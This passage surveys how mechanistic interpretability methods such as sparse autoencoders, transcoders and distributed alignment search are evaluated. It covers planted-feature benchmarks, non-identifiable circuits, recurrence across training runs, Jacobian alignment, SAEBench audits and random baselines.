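Passing an easy test, such as one with a few perpendicular features, is only weak evidence that a method works, since many methods that don't work on language models pass it too. Failing it is strong evidence against the method. On a hard test, such as one with 3,200 features crowded into 100 dimensions, a pass is stronger evidence than a failure. A failure on the hard test should therefore count less against a method than a failure on the easy one.

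A test is easy for a method if the method's assumptions hold in it. The SAE's assumptions hold in the Sparse Transformer, so its low score there is serious. That score counts against one way of training an SAE but not necessarily against all SAEs, because different designs had widely different results in the test with crowded features.

A failure is weaker evidence against a method when the test network violates the method's assumptions. An SAE that gives each feature a single direction can't represent a two-dimensional feature as one unit. Whether this limitation matters for a language model depends on how many such features the model has.

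A pass supports a method only for networks like the ones in the test. Suppose a circuit-discovery method finds the right circuit in all 16 networks from the main evaluation of *InterpBench*. If those networks were a random sample from a larger family, the method could still fail on about 17% of the family, because a method with that failure rate has a 5% chance of passing 16 times in a row. With 86 passes, the same calculation gives 3.4%. But no number of passes within this family can put an upper bound on the failure rate on Gemma, which is outside it.

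### When the test shares the method's assumptions

Most tests with planted features build activations as sparse sums of directions, which is the structure SAEs assume. The Sparse Transformer keeps only its strongest activations, as do the SAE and the transcoder that Korznikov and colleagues tested on it. A method might pass such tests because they contain only the kind of structure it can find.

Tests that plant each feature as a single direction leave out at least some of the structure in language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that GPT-2's SAE features for the days of the week together trace out a circle. Describing a position on a circle takes two dimensions, so these tests have no equivalent. Small recurrent networks can store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, but *How Causal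 Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. Planting features as directions is therefore a reasonable starting point, but tests should also include some features that need several dimensions.

Tests that share a method's assumptions can still expose faults. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. To represent a blue square, an SAE with one entry for each of these six features needs two active entries, while an SAE with one entry for each of the nine combinations needs only one. The pressure for sparsity therefore favours the combinations, even if the network handles colour and shape separately. If the six true directions are perpendicular and equally strong, each combination has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its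 colour and shape directions, so the MMCS is also 0.71. The nine-entry dictionary contains none of the true features, even though the activations are exactly the sparse sums that an SAE assumes.

### When the student differs from its teacher

A student network can match its teacher's outputs with different neurons, as the museum student did. If a method's description of such a student is scored against the teacher, an accurate description can score badly and a false one can score well.

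Experimenters can deal with this problem because they have the student's weights as well as the teacher's. They can check the overlaps first and use only students that specialised, or they can score the method against the student's own neurons. In the second case, the teacher still shows which student neurons are copies of one another and which contribute nothing.

Hand-built students provide a further check. Mele and colleagues used them to link the larger selections needed for trained students to small deviations in the weights. Without this comparison, the larger selections could have looked like a failure of the method.

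### When several explanations fit one network

Knowing every weight in a network may not be enough to determine which algorithm it uses. The earlier identifiability theorems concern a different question, which is whether a network's outputs determine its weights.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. The network computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of its inputs, A and B, is true. One algorithm for XOR computes "A or B" and "A and B", then checks whether the first is true and the second false. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then checks whether either is true.

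The researchers ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons of each subnetwork as logic gates, with every gate's value following from the values before it. They found 45,543 such readings, an average of 536 per subnetwork. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

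Such ambiguity can arise, for example, in a neuron that adds the two inputs. Its activation is 0 if both inputs are 0, 1 if only one is 1, and 2 if both are 1. If we count every activation above 0 as "true", the neuron computes "A or B". If we count only 2 as "true", it computes "A and B". The rest of the network rules out some readings, but hundreds remained in this experiment.

Larger networks had more circuit readings. The median was 38 with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so more demanding tasks may reduce ambiguity.

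These criteria are fairly lenient. A subnetwork that computes XOR alone may not be the part the full network relies on, and some of the 85 subnetworks probably differ only in connections that have little effect. But Méloux and colleagues also found ambiguity in a network they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, whose last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Flexible methods that find any algorithm

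The danger is greater if the method can adapt its interpretation of the network to fit the hypothesis. Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts with a proposed algorithm and looks for one of its variables in a layer of the network. It learns a reversible map that rewrites the layer's activations in new coordinates, and assigns some of these coordinates to the variable. It then swaps those coordinates between two inputs, converts the result back into activations and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

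*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, this test can succeed perfectly for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs always produce different activations and that every output is reachable from every layer. The map can then recover the network's input from its activations, compute the algorithm's variable itself and produce activations that lead to the desired output, so the test can succeed even if the network doesn't implement the algorithm.

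Their experiments also used networks that couldn't do the task. In a small network with random weights, a non-linear map reached over 80% accuracy on a task with two possible answers. In untrained Pythia language models, non-linear maps reached 100% on indirect object identification. In the largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, the most complex map had almost perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

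Linear maps were more informative because their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the non-linear map on different names, its accuracy was low. This suggests that the map had partly memorised the training names, and that testing on new inputs can expose some false explanations.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that restricting DAS to linear maps helps but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, but has no outgoing connections. A second neuron is at −0.5 for both, and makes the verb plural if it rises above zero. Take a sentence with a masculine subject and replace the component of its activations along the diagonal, the direction in which both neurons increase equally, with the component from a sentence with a feminine subject.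 This raises both neurons by 1, so the second goes to +0.5 and the verb becomes plural. The swap itself created this link between gender and the verb, but the result makes it look as if the network uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

The researchers found this false link between gender and verb number in a real model, Pythia 1B. Another of their examples is more worrying because it is plausible. A benchmark for interpretability methods includes the hypothesis that a language model adding two-digit numbers has a variable for carrying the one. For 27 + 64, switching this variable off should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotating the activations didn't reveal such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but a slightly more flexible linear map did. Removing the two dimensions that the map had identified lowered the model's accuracy on additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing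 two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

Changing the two dimensions is therefore enough to change the answer, but addition barely depends on them. This isn't conclusive, because other parts of the model might have compensated for the removal. But a benchmark that counts the carry variable as correct would score the more flexible method higher for finding something the model probably doesn't use.

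Researchers already disagreed about whether such results count as errors. According to the 2026 paper, Makelov and colleagues had called similar effects illusions because they rely on directions that don't affect the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can also lie partly along such directions.

### Dictionaries without a final list of features

SAEs face a related problem because their features depend on dictionary size. Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be split further. They compared eight SAEs with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for one layer of GPT-2 small, and two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

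One test of completeness was to insert entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A better reconstruction meant that the entry added information the smaller SAE lacked, and a worse one meant that it duplicated information. Of the 1,536 entries in the larger SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smaller one. One of these fires on "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. When this entry is active, the smaller SAE's squared error rises by 0.59, twice as much as the larger SAE's.

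To test whether features can be split, the researchers trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a large SAE. The second SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four to represent each vector. The entries it used for the large SAE's "Albert Einstein" feature included ones for scientists, famous people and Germany. In a multiple-choice test, GPT-4o-mini saw descriptions of the entries for one feature and had to pick that feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

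This is good evidence that the entries of a large SAE share meaningful parts, but weaker evidence that they aren't real features, because the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. A network could also have a separate Einstein feature whose direction overlaps with the direction for scientists because both features affect later layers similarly.

Tests with planted features have one correct list of features by design. They can't show how a method behaves when a network has several equally good lists, or when the right level of detail depends on the question being asked.

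### Does a test need a unique answer?

Much of this difficulty goes away if the test is narrower, such as checking whether a method recovered a teacher's weight vectors. That question often has a unique answer, apart from the known symmetries. Whether those vectors are the best description of what the network does is a separate question. A compiled program is one correct explanation of the network it was compiled into. Another explanation that correctly predicts the effect of every intervention isn't wrong, so a fair score should accept it too.

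Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations can be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control a network. But if the aim is to find out whether a model reached an answer by a particular route, incompatible explanations can't all be acceptable, because they would lead to different conclusions.

### Tuning a method to the benchmark

Knowing the answer can affect a test's result, because researchers can use it to choose the method's settings. In Conjecture's early test, the researchers could identify which sparsity penalties worked because they had planted the features. Korznikov and colleagues initially gave both of their methods the reference layer's width and number of active neurons. This is fair for comparing methods, but nobody could choose the settings for a language model this way.

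Repeated use of a benchmark also inflates the scores. Suppose developers try 20 versions of a method, each with a true score of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs. The best of the 20 will score about 0.74 on average, so the developers may report an improvement that doesn't exist. On new networks, the same version would average 0.70.

Tuning a method on test networks is legitimate if it fixes a weakness that the method also has on the target network. Sharkey and colleagues note that benchmarks have driven steady progress in other areas of machine learning. But it is hard to tell such progress from adaptation to one set of test networks, and more runs on the same networks can't distinguish them.

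### Designing a stronger test

Experimenters can strengthen the case for resemblance by changing one property of the test networks at a time, such as how often features occur together or how many dimensions each feature needs. They can then find the point at which a method stops working and judge whether the target network is likely to lie beyond it. Training the reference network more than once matters too. Korznikov and colleagues released 35 models with different widths and levels of sparsity, but they trained all of them from the same random seed with the data in the same order.

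Researchers should choose a method's settings on one group of networks and score it on another, preferably one that other people built. The rule for choosing settings must also work without knowledge of the networks' true structure. Checking how similar the decoder vectors are to one another, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest, meets this condition, but choosing the penalty with the best MMCS doesn't, because that score is measured against the true features.

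Random vectors give a chance level for cosine scores, but more flexible methods need stricter baselines. An experimenter can apply the method to an untrained network, or use it to look for a mechanism that the network shouldn't have, such as a link from gender to verb number. If the method succeeds in either case, its success on the real target is little evidence that it works. Removing the structure the method found, as in the addition experiment, tests whether the network depends on it.

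Predictions are more convincing if researchers make them before they see the network's true structure. One team could build a network and keep its structure secret while another applies the method. The second team would write down which features or steps it had found, how the output should change after specified swaps on new inputs, and what result would count as a failure. A method that had only fitted its examples would probably mispredict the effects of some swaps, and its users couldn't reinterpret the result afterwards.

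## Evaluation where no reference network exists

Nobody has a list of the features in Gemma or Llama, so researchers can only judge methods on such models through indirect checks, each of which misses some errors. They can retrain the method and see which features recur, or compare its account of a layer with how the layer behaves. They can also score it on tasks where people know part of the answer, and check whether a partly random baseline scores just as well.

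### Features that return in a second run

If two SAEs trained from different random weights learn the same feature, the feature is less likely to be an accident of training. Expand-and-Cluster used the same idea to recover a teacher's neurons from several students. It could rely on a theorem that every perfect student contains a copy of each teacher neuron, but no such theorem covers SAEs trained on a language model.

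Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 entries each on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The SAEs were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. They paired the entries one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted an entry as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of entries were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 entries on a layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

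Some of the unshared entries had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its cosine similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. An easily interpreted feature can therefore fail to recur, perhaps because a single run finds only some of the available features.

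Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs to see whether more runs would fill the gaps. If every entry had the same 42% chance of turning up in any other run, the share missing from all eight other SAEs would be 0.58⁸, or about 1%. The actual share was about 35%, so some entries recur in nearly every run while many others almost never do. Measuring recurrence can't show whether the entries that rarely recur are real but rare features from a huge pool or artifacts of training.

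Overlap between runs fell as the dictionaries got wider and as more entries were active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses.

Dictionaries can also agree partly because they were trained from the same random seed. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had initialised every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection with the same seed. Another group had found closely matching features in Gemma Scope SAEs for neighbouring layers, and the shared seed probably contributed to the match.

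Even when SAEs are trained from independent starts, checking which features recur does not reveal errors that training favours. In the tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, an SAE with too few active entries tilted its features towards others that often occurred with them, because this lowered the reconstruction error. The same tilt would lower a second SAE's error, so the wrong features would recur.

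### Neuron features in transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the comparison with transcoders and found that most of the recurring features match single neurons. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its incoming and outgoing vectors both match those of the same neuron, usually with cosines above 0.7. In principle, a neuron feature should also fire with the neuron and play the same role in circuits, but they counted these features using only the weights.

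In late layers, neuron features were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for over half of all activations in most of the 13 public transcoders, because they fired more than ten times as often as other features on average. In Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, their share of the late-layer dictionary rose with model size from 5.9% to 37.1%, and their share of activations rose from 57.9% to 82.8%. Part of this increase occurred because the larger models had more neurons to match, while the transcoders all had the same width. Neuron features were rare in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B.

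For the test of recurrence, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The percentages in this table follow from their counts:

| Dictionary size | Features that recur | Share of these that are neuron features | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% | 94% | 9% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 74% | 94% | 6% |
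| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% | 94% | 5% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% | 91% | 1% |

The last two columns are the most informative because they account for the wider dictionaries having many more features that match no neuron. At every size, about nine in ten features that match a neuron reappeared, compared with fewer than one in ten of the others. The layer has 20,480 neurons if each is counted twice, once for positive and once for negative activations. Even a dictionary with a million entries yielded hardly more stable features than that.

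Neuron features made up a smaller share of activations in these transcoders than in the public ones, at 13% to 25%. All recurring features together made up 14% to 30%, so most of the activations a user would see in such a transcoder come from features that a second run would not reproduce.

The initial weights explain part of the instability. In the TopK transcoders, the incoming vectors of features that matched no neuron had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting values, while the median for those that matched a neuron was close to zero. Features that stay near a random start will differ between runs. In the JumpReLU transcoders, by contrast, most active features turned well away from their starting values whether or not they matched a neuron.

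Shabalin and Piotrowski also initialized the incoming vectors of some transcoders to neuron directions plus a little noise. At a looser threshold of 0.5, the share of features aligned with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. Two runs initialized this way would probably agree very well, but their agreement would be weak evidence of which features the layer has.

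### Agreement with the layer's own response

Recurrence is measured by comparing one learned dictionary with another, without using the language model, whereas evaluation with the Jacobian does use the model. The Jacobian is a table of numbers that describes how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input. The entry in row i and column j is the change in output i per unit of change in input j. For a transcoder, the Jacobian is a sum over the active features. Each feature contributes the outer product of its outgoing and incoming vectors, multiplied by the slope of its activation function.

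Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's, with each treated as one long list of numbers. A simplified version of Olah's false unit shows why this is useful. Suppose a layer computes the absolute value of each of three inputs, and the input is (1, 1, 1). Raising one input raises only the corresponding output, so the layer's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A transcoder with a single unit that averages the inputs and writes that average to all three outputs also gives (1, 1, 1), but all nine entries of its Jacobian are ⅓. The alignment is therefore only 1/√3, or about 0.58, even though the reconstruction is perfect.

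Shabalin and Piotrowski measured an alignment of about 0.3 for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and a public transcoder. Neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while the remaining features together reached only about 0.05. They found the same pattern in other layers. If the two groups' contributions are perpendicular, even the best possible weighting of the remaining features could raise the total alignment only from 0.300 to 0.304.

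This evidence is more independent than the match with neurons, because a layer has the same Jacobian however one divides it into units. A feature that correctly combined several neurons could therefore score well. But an alignment of 0.3 is still low. After rescaling, the transcoder's Jacobian accounts for only 9% of the sum of squares of the layer's, so the neuron features describe the layer's local behaviour better than the other features do, but not well. Keeping only the layer's most active neurons worked as well as the transcoder or better in late layers.

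The test would miss a transcoder that responds correctly to small changes but wrongly to large ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski list this as a limitation because they did not check how the transcoders respond to larger interventions. Each of their 13 transcoders imitates a single layer of a dense model, in which every neuron can take part in processing every token. Many of the largest open models instead send each token through only some of their parts. The researchers studied only strong neuron activations and did not explain a substantial number of JumpReLU features that recur without matching a neuron.

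### Switching a feature off

Another way to test the model directly is to remove a feature's contribution and see what changes. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neuron features for them in three public transcoders, and removing those features' contributions reduced the model's accuracy on additions from 94.3% to 30.6%. By contrast, removing the carry variable that a flexible search had found in the same model hardly affected accuracy.

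A large drop shows that the model depends on what the experimenter removed, but not that the removed pieces are the natural units. Switching off an arbitrary mixture of the 28 neurons would probably hurt addition too. A small drop is also ambiguous, because other parts of the model may compensate.

The size of the effect also depends on where one measures it. An SAE entry may fire on hundreds of tokens, and researchers usually switch it off at the token where it fires most strongly. Noël (2026) points out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that this token depends on the SAE, so comparisons between two SAEs often use different tokens. He trained six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B from the same initial weights, so entries with the same number started with the same direction. In any two of these SAEs, an entry fired most strongly on the same token in 13.9% of cases, compared with 3.5% for tokens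 chosen at random from those where the entry fired.

Differences between SAEs in how much particular entries mattered made up 7.6% of the variance in the results when measured at each SAE's preferred token. This share was indistinguishable from zero at common tokens. For Gemma 3 1B, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%. The apparent differences arose mainly because the measurements came from different places in the text. These six SAEs shared their initial weights, so independently trained ones may well differ more.

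### Games and tasks with a partly known answer

A model trained to predict moves in chess or Othello needs some record of the board, and the rules determine which piece is on which square after every move. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues used these known positions in 2024 to score SAEs on such models, according to Chanin (2026), *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* An SAE scores well if its entries correspond to facts such as "there is a knight on F3".

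This reference covers thousands of positions without human labelling, but it describes the game rather than the network. Suppose a model represents whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is, instead of whether it is white or black. An SAE that found exactly this feature would lose points against a reference that labels pieces by colour. The reference also leaves out anything the model has learned about strategy, so a dictionary could match every square and still miss the features that determine the next move.

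In 2024, Makelov, Lange and Nanda built a supervised dictionary for indirect object identification, the name-completion task. A supervised dictionary assigns a direction to each property that people label, such as which name appears twice or which comes first. The direction can be, for example, the average activation of all sentences with that property. Researchers can compare an SAE's entries with these directions or test which of the two gives better control over the model's answers.

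Such a dictionary contains only the properties its makers thought of. If it controls the model well, those properties are probably enough for the task, but an SAE that divides them differently isn't necessarily wrong. The hand-found circuit for this task similarly left out an MLP that researchers had not studied.

Later work has mostly compared SAEs with supervised methods. Chanin reports a 2025 finding by Kantamneni and colleagues that classifiers using SAE entries did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations, including when labelled data were scarce or noisy. Wu and colleagues found that prompting and a simple difference between average activations steered models better than SAEs. These results count against SAEs as tools for finding or changing a concept that someone can already label. They are weaker evidence about how well SAEs find features that nobody has thought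 of, which is a main reason for using an unsupervised method.

### SAEBench and its proxy scores

SAEBench, released in 2025, collects tests of this kind into a standard suite. Chanin audited six of its scores. He ran each test repeatedly on the same SAE, tracked the scores during SAE training, and compared three of the scores with the true quality of SAEs trained on the planted features of *SynthSAEBench*. He could not do this comparison for two of the other scores because they need real language, which planted features don't provide.

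| Score | What it measures | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | how well a few entries detect a labelled concept | follows true quality, but reaches its ceiling early |
| sae-probes | the same, with 113 data sets instead of 5 | the most reliable of the six |
| Automated interpretation | how well a written description predicts when an entry fires | little noise, no comparison with planted features |
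| RAVEL | whether an edit changes one fact about an entity and leaves others alone | little noise in the combined score, no comparison with planted features |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | whether removing the entries for one class harms only that class's classifier | unrelated to the accuracy of the SAE's directions at the usual setting |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | whether removing the entries for an unwanted cue makes a biased classifier fairer | ranks a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs |

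SCR and TPP scores can also get worse as an SAE trains, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. When SCR removes 500 entries, SAEs with more accurate directions tend to score lower (rank correlation −0.64). Chanin advises against using either score.

The better scores still don't reliably detect the small differences that developers care about. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random seeds each. On several scores, including sparse probing with one entry, a different variant scored best for each seed. A developer who trained each variant once would have picked the best one more or less at random. Sparse probing with 16 entries barely distinguished the SAEs on the planted features. Nearly every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their average cosine with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

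Probing can also suggest that a unit represents a concept when it doesn't. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's search for two-word phrases, the best neuron for each phrase had an average AUC of 0.988, but the texts that activated those neurons most strongly almost never contained the phrase. A neuron may respond somewhat more to a phrase than to the comparison texts and still respond far more to something else.

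The audit is a good use of known structure because it tests the scores before anyone relies on them for a real model. But its results apply to real models only to the extent that the planted features resemble real ones. Chanin acknowledges that even a score that passes the audit could be biased on language models in ways nobody can measure.

### SAEs with random parts

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a method that had learned nothing would score. For this reason, Mele and colleagues compared the neurons they selected with random subsets of neurons. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues made a similar comparison using SAEs in which part of each SAE was kept random.

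The researchers started with the test with 3,200 crowded planted features, in which TopK recovered far more features than the other three designs. TopK also did best when they reran all four on *SynthSAEBench*. With 20 active entries, it had an MMCS of 0.64, while the others scored between 0.31 and 0.44. Matryoshka came last, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that it recovered features best on the same benchmark. The two groups trained their SAEs with different settings and used different scores, so rankings of SAE designs seem to depend on such choices even when the true features are known.

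For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They trained these alongside ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, with the same data order and number of active entries. The results are averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 entries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Guessing would score 0.5 on probing.

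| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one entry | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing score comes from RAVEL. In one example, the experimenter transfers entries from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 for readability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Some entries of the soft-frozen and frozen-encoder SAEs had clear themes, such as measurements or words for kindness.

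Korznikov and colleagues overstate these results when they say that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. Their abstract uses the frozen decoder for the probing comparison and the soft-frozen decoder for the editing comparison, but no single baseline is close to trained SAEs on both. Their appendix reports significance tests across several layers, models and designs. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing and in 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per SAE, the tests may have missed real differences in the remaining 19 comparisons.

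The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that value. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random vectors would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given direction. The baseline can therefore learn much about real features without matching any exactly. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.68, but that limit still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a perpendicular direction.

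The editing test is uninformative in two of the three layers. Its score averages the success of the intended change and the preservation of everything else, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. In layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs and the baselines all scored between 0.48 and 0.53. They matched mainly because none could edit the facts reliably.

These objections apply less to the probing result. The SAE with a frozen decoder improved on chance by 87% as much as the fully trained SAE did, although its decoder directions were not learned. A dictionary with tens of thousands of entries will contain some that correlate with almost any concept. A high probing score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

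Later papers on SAE evaluation, including those by Chanin and Noël, cite the finding without disputing it. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines and report the gap for each score. Such baselines should otherwise resemble the trained SAE as closely as possible. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), for example, SAEs with random decoders had more active features than the trained ones and explained less of the variance, so they differed in more than their decoder directions.

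Another baseline keeps the SAE's normal training but randomises the language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found readability and quality scores similar to those of SAEs for trained transformers. A later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the claim to "many settings". Random transformers have learned nothing about language, so their readable features must come from patterns in the text that survive random processing. This baseline therefore measures how much of a score an SAE can get when the model has learned nothing to find. It complements the random-decoder baseline, which measures how much an SAE can get without learning directions.

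### Comparing two models without interpreting either

The remaining substitute compares two language models directly. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two models use the same algorithm, without identifying it. If a large model and a small one turned out to be equivalent on a task, researchers could study the small one instead.

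The method first makes variants of each model by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. These variants should still follow the original algorithm. It then repeatedly compares two distances. One is between two variants of the same model, and the other is between variants of the two different models. The distance is small if a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's. If p is the share of comparisons in which the variants of the same model are closer, the score is

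congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|

If the models use the same algorithm, their variants should be mixed together, so p is about 0.5 and the score is near 1. If variants of the same model are always closer to each other than to variants of a different model, p is 1 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva checked the congruity score on networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six programs for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and used the training method from *InterpBench* to make 100 networks for each program. Networks that followed the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

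Sun and Toneva then applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit and the Pythia models another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but the families also differ in their training data and architecture. Either difference could make activations more similar within a family, even if all the models used the same algorithm. Two pairs of models from different families scored unexpectedly high, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain.

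A third experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2. Predicting the next word had a congruity of 0.48 with identifying parts of speech. The congruity was higher when the next token was a closing bracket or the end of a sentence, which would make sense if these depend mainly on grammar. But 0.48 is slightly higher than the average congruity between different sorting programs, so a middling score does not mean the same thing across tasks.

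Researchers using the method also need to know which components they can safely change. For indirect object identification, Sun and Toneva took this information from published circuits, and any error in those circuits would carry over into the variants. Even a correct finding of equivalence only transfers an interpretation from one model to another, so researchers who have misunderstood the small model will misunderstand the large one in the same way.

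### Existence, usefulness and consistency

These substitutes provide three kinds of evidence. Existence tests compare a feature with something in the model or check whether the model depends on the feature. Usefulness tests measure what people can do with the feature. Consistency tests measure only whether separate results agree.

| Substitute | Kind of evidence | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
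| Jacobian alignment | existence, for small changes in one layer | a wrong response to large changes |
| Switching features off | existence, as dependence on the removed part | a real part divided into the wrong units |
| Board states and supervised dictionaries | existence of properties chosen in advance | a wrong or missing feature that nobody labelled |
| Probing, editing and readable descriptions | usefulness | a unit that only correlates with the concept |
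| Recurrence across training runs | consistency | the same wrong feature in every run |
| Interpretive equivalence | consistency between models | similarity that comes from shared data or architecture |

The table omits random baselines because they supply a chance level for the other tests. They matter most in tests of usefulness, where large dictionaries can score well by luck.

Tests of existence and usefulness can give different results for the same feature. Transcoder features for two-word phrases detect those phrases far more cleanly than any neuron does, which makes them useful for finding the phrases in a text. But features that match no neuron rarely recur, and together they contribute little to Jacobian alignment. Such a feature can still be used to search for a phrase, but explaining why the model produced its next word requires separate evidence that the model uses the feature.
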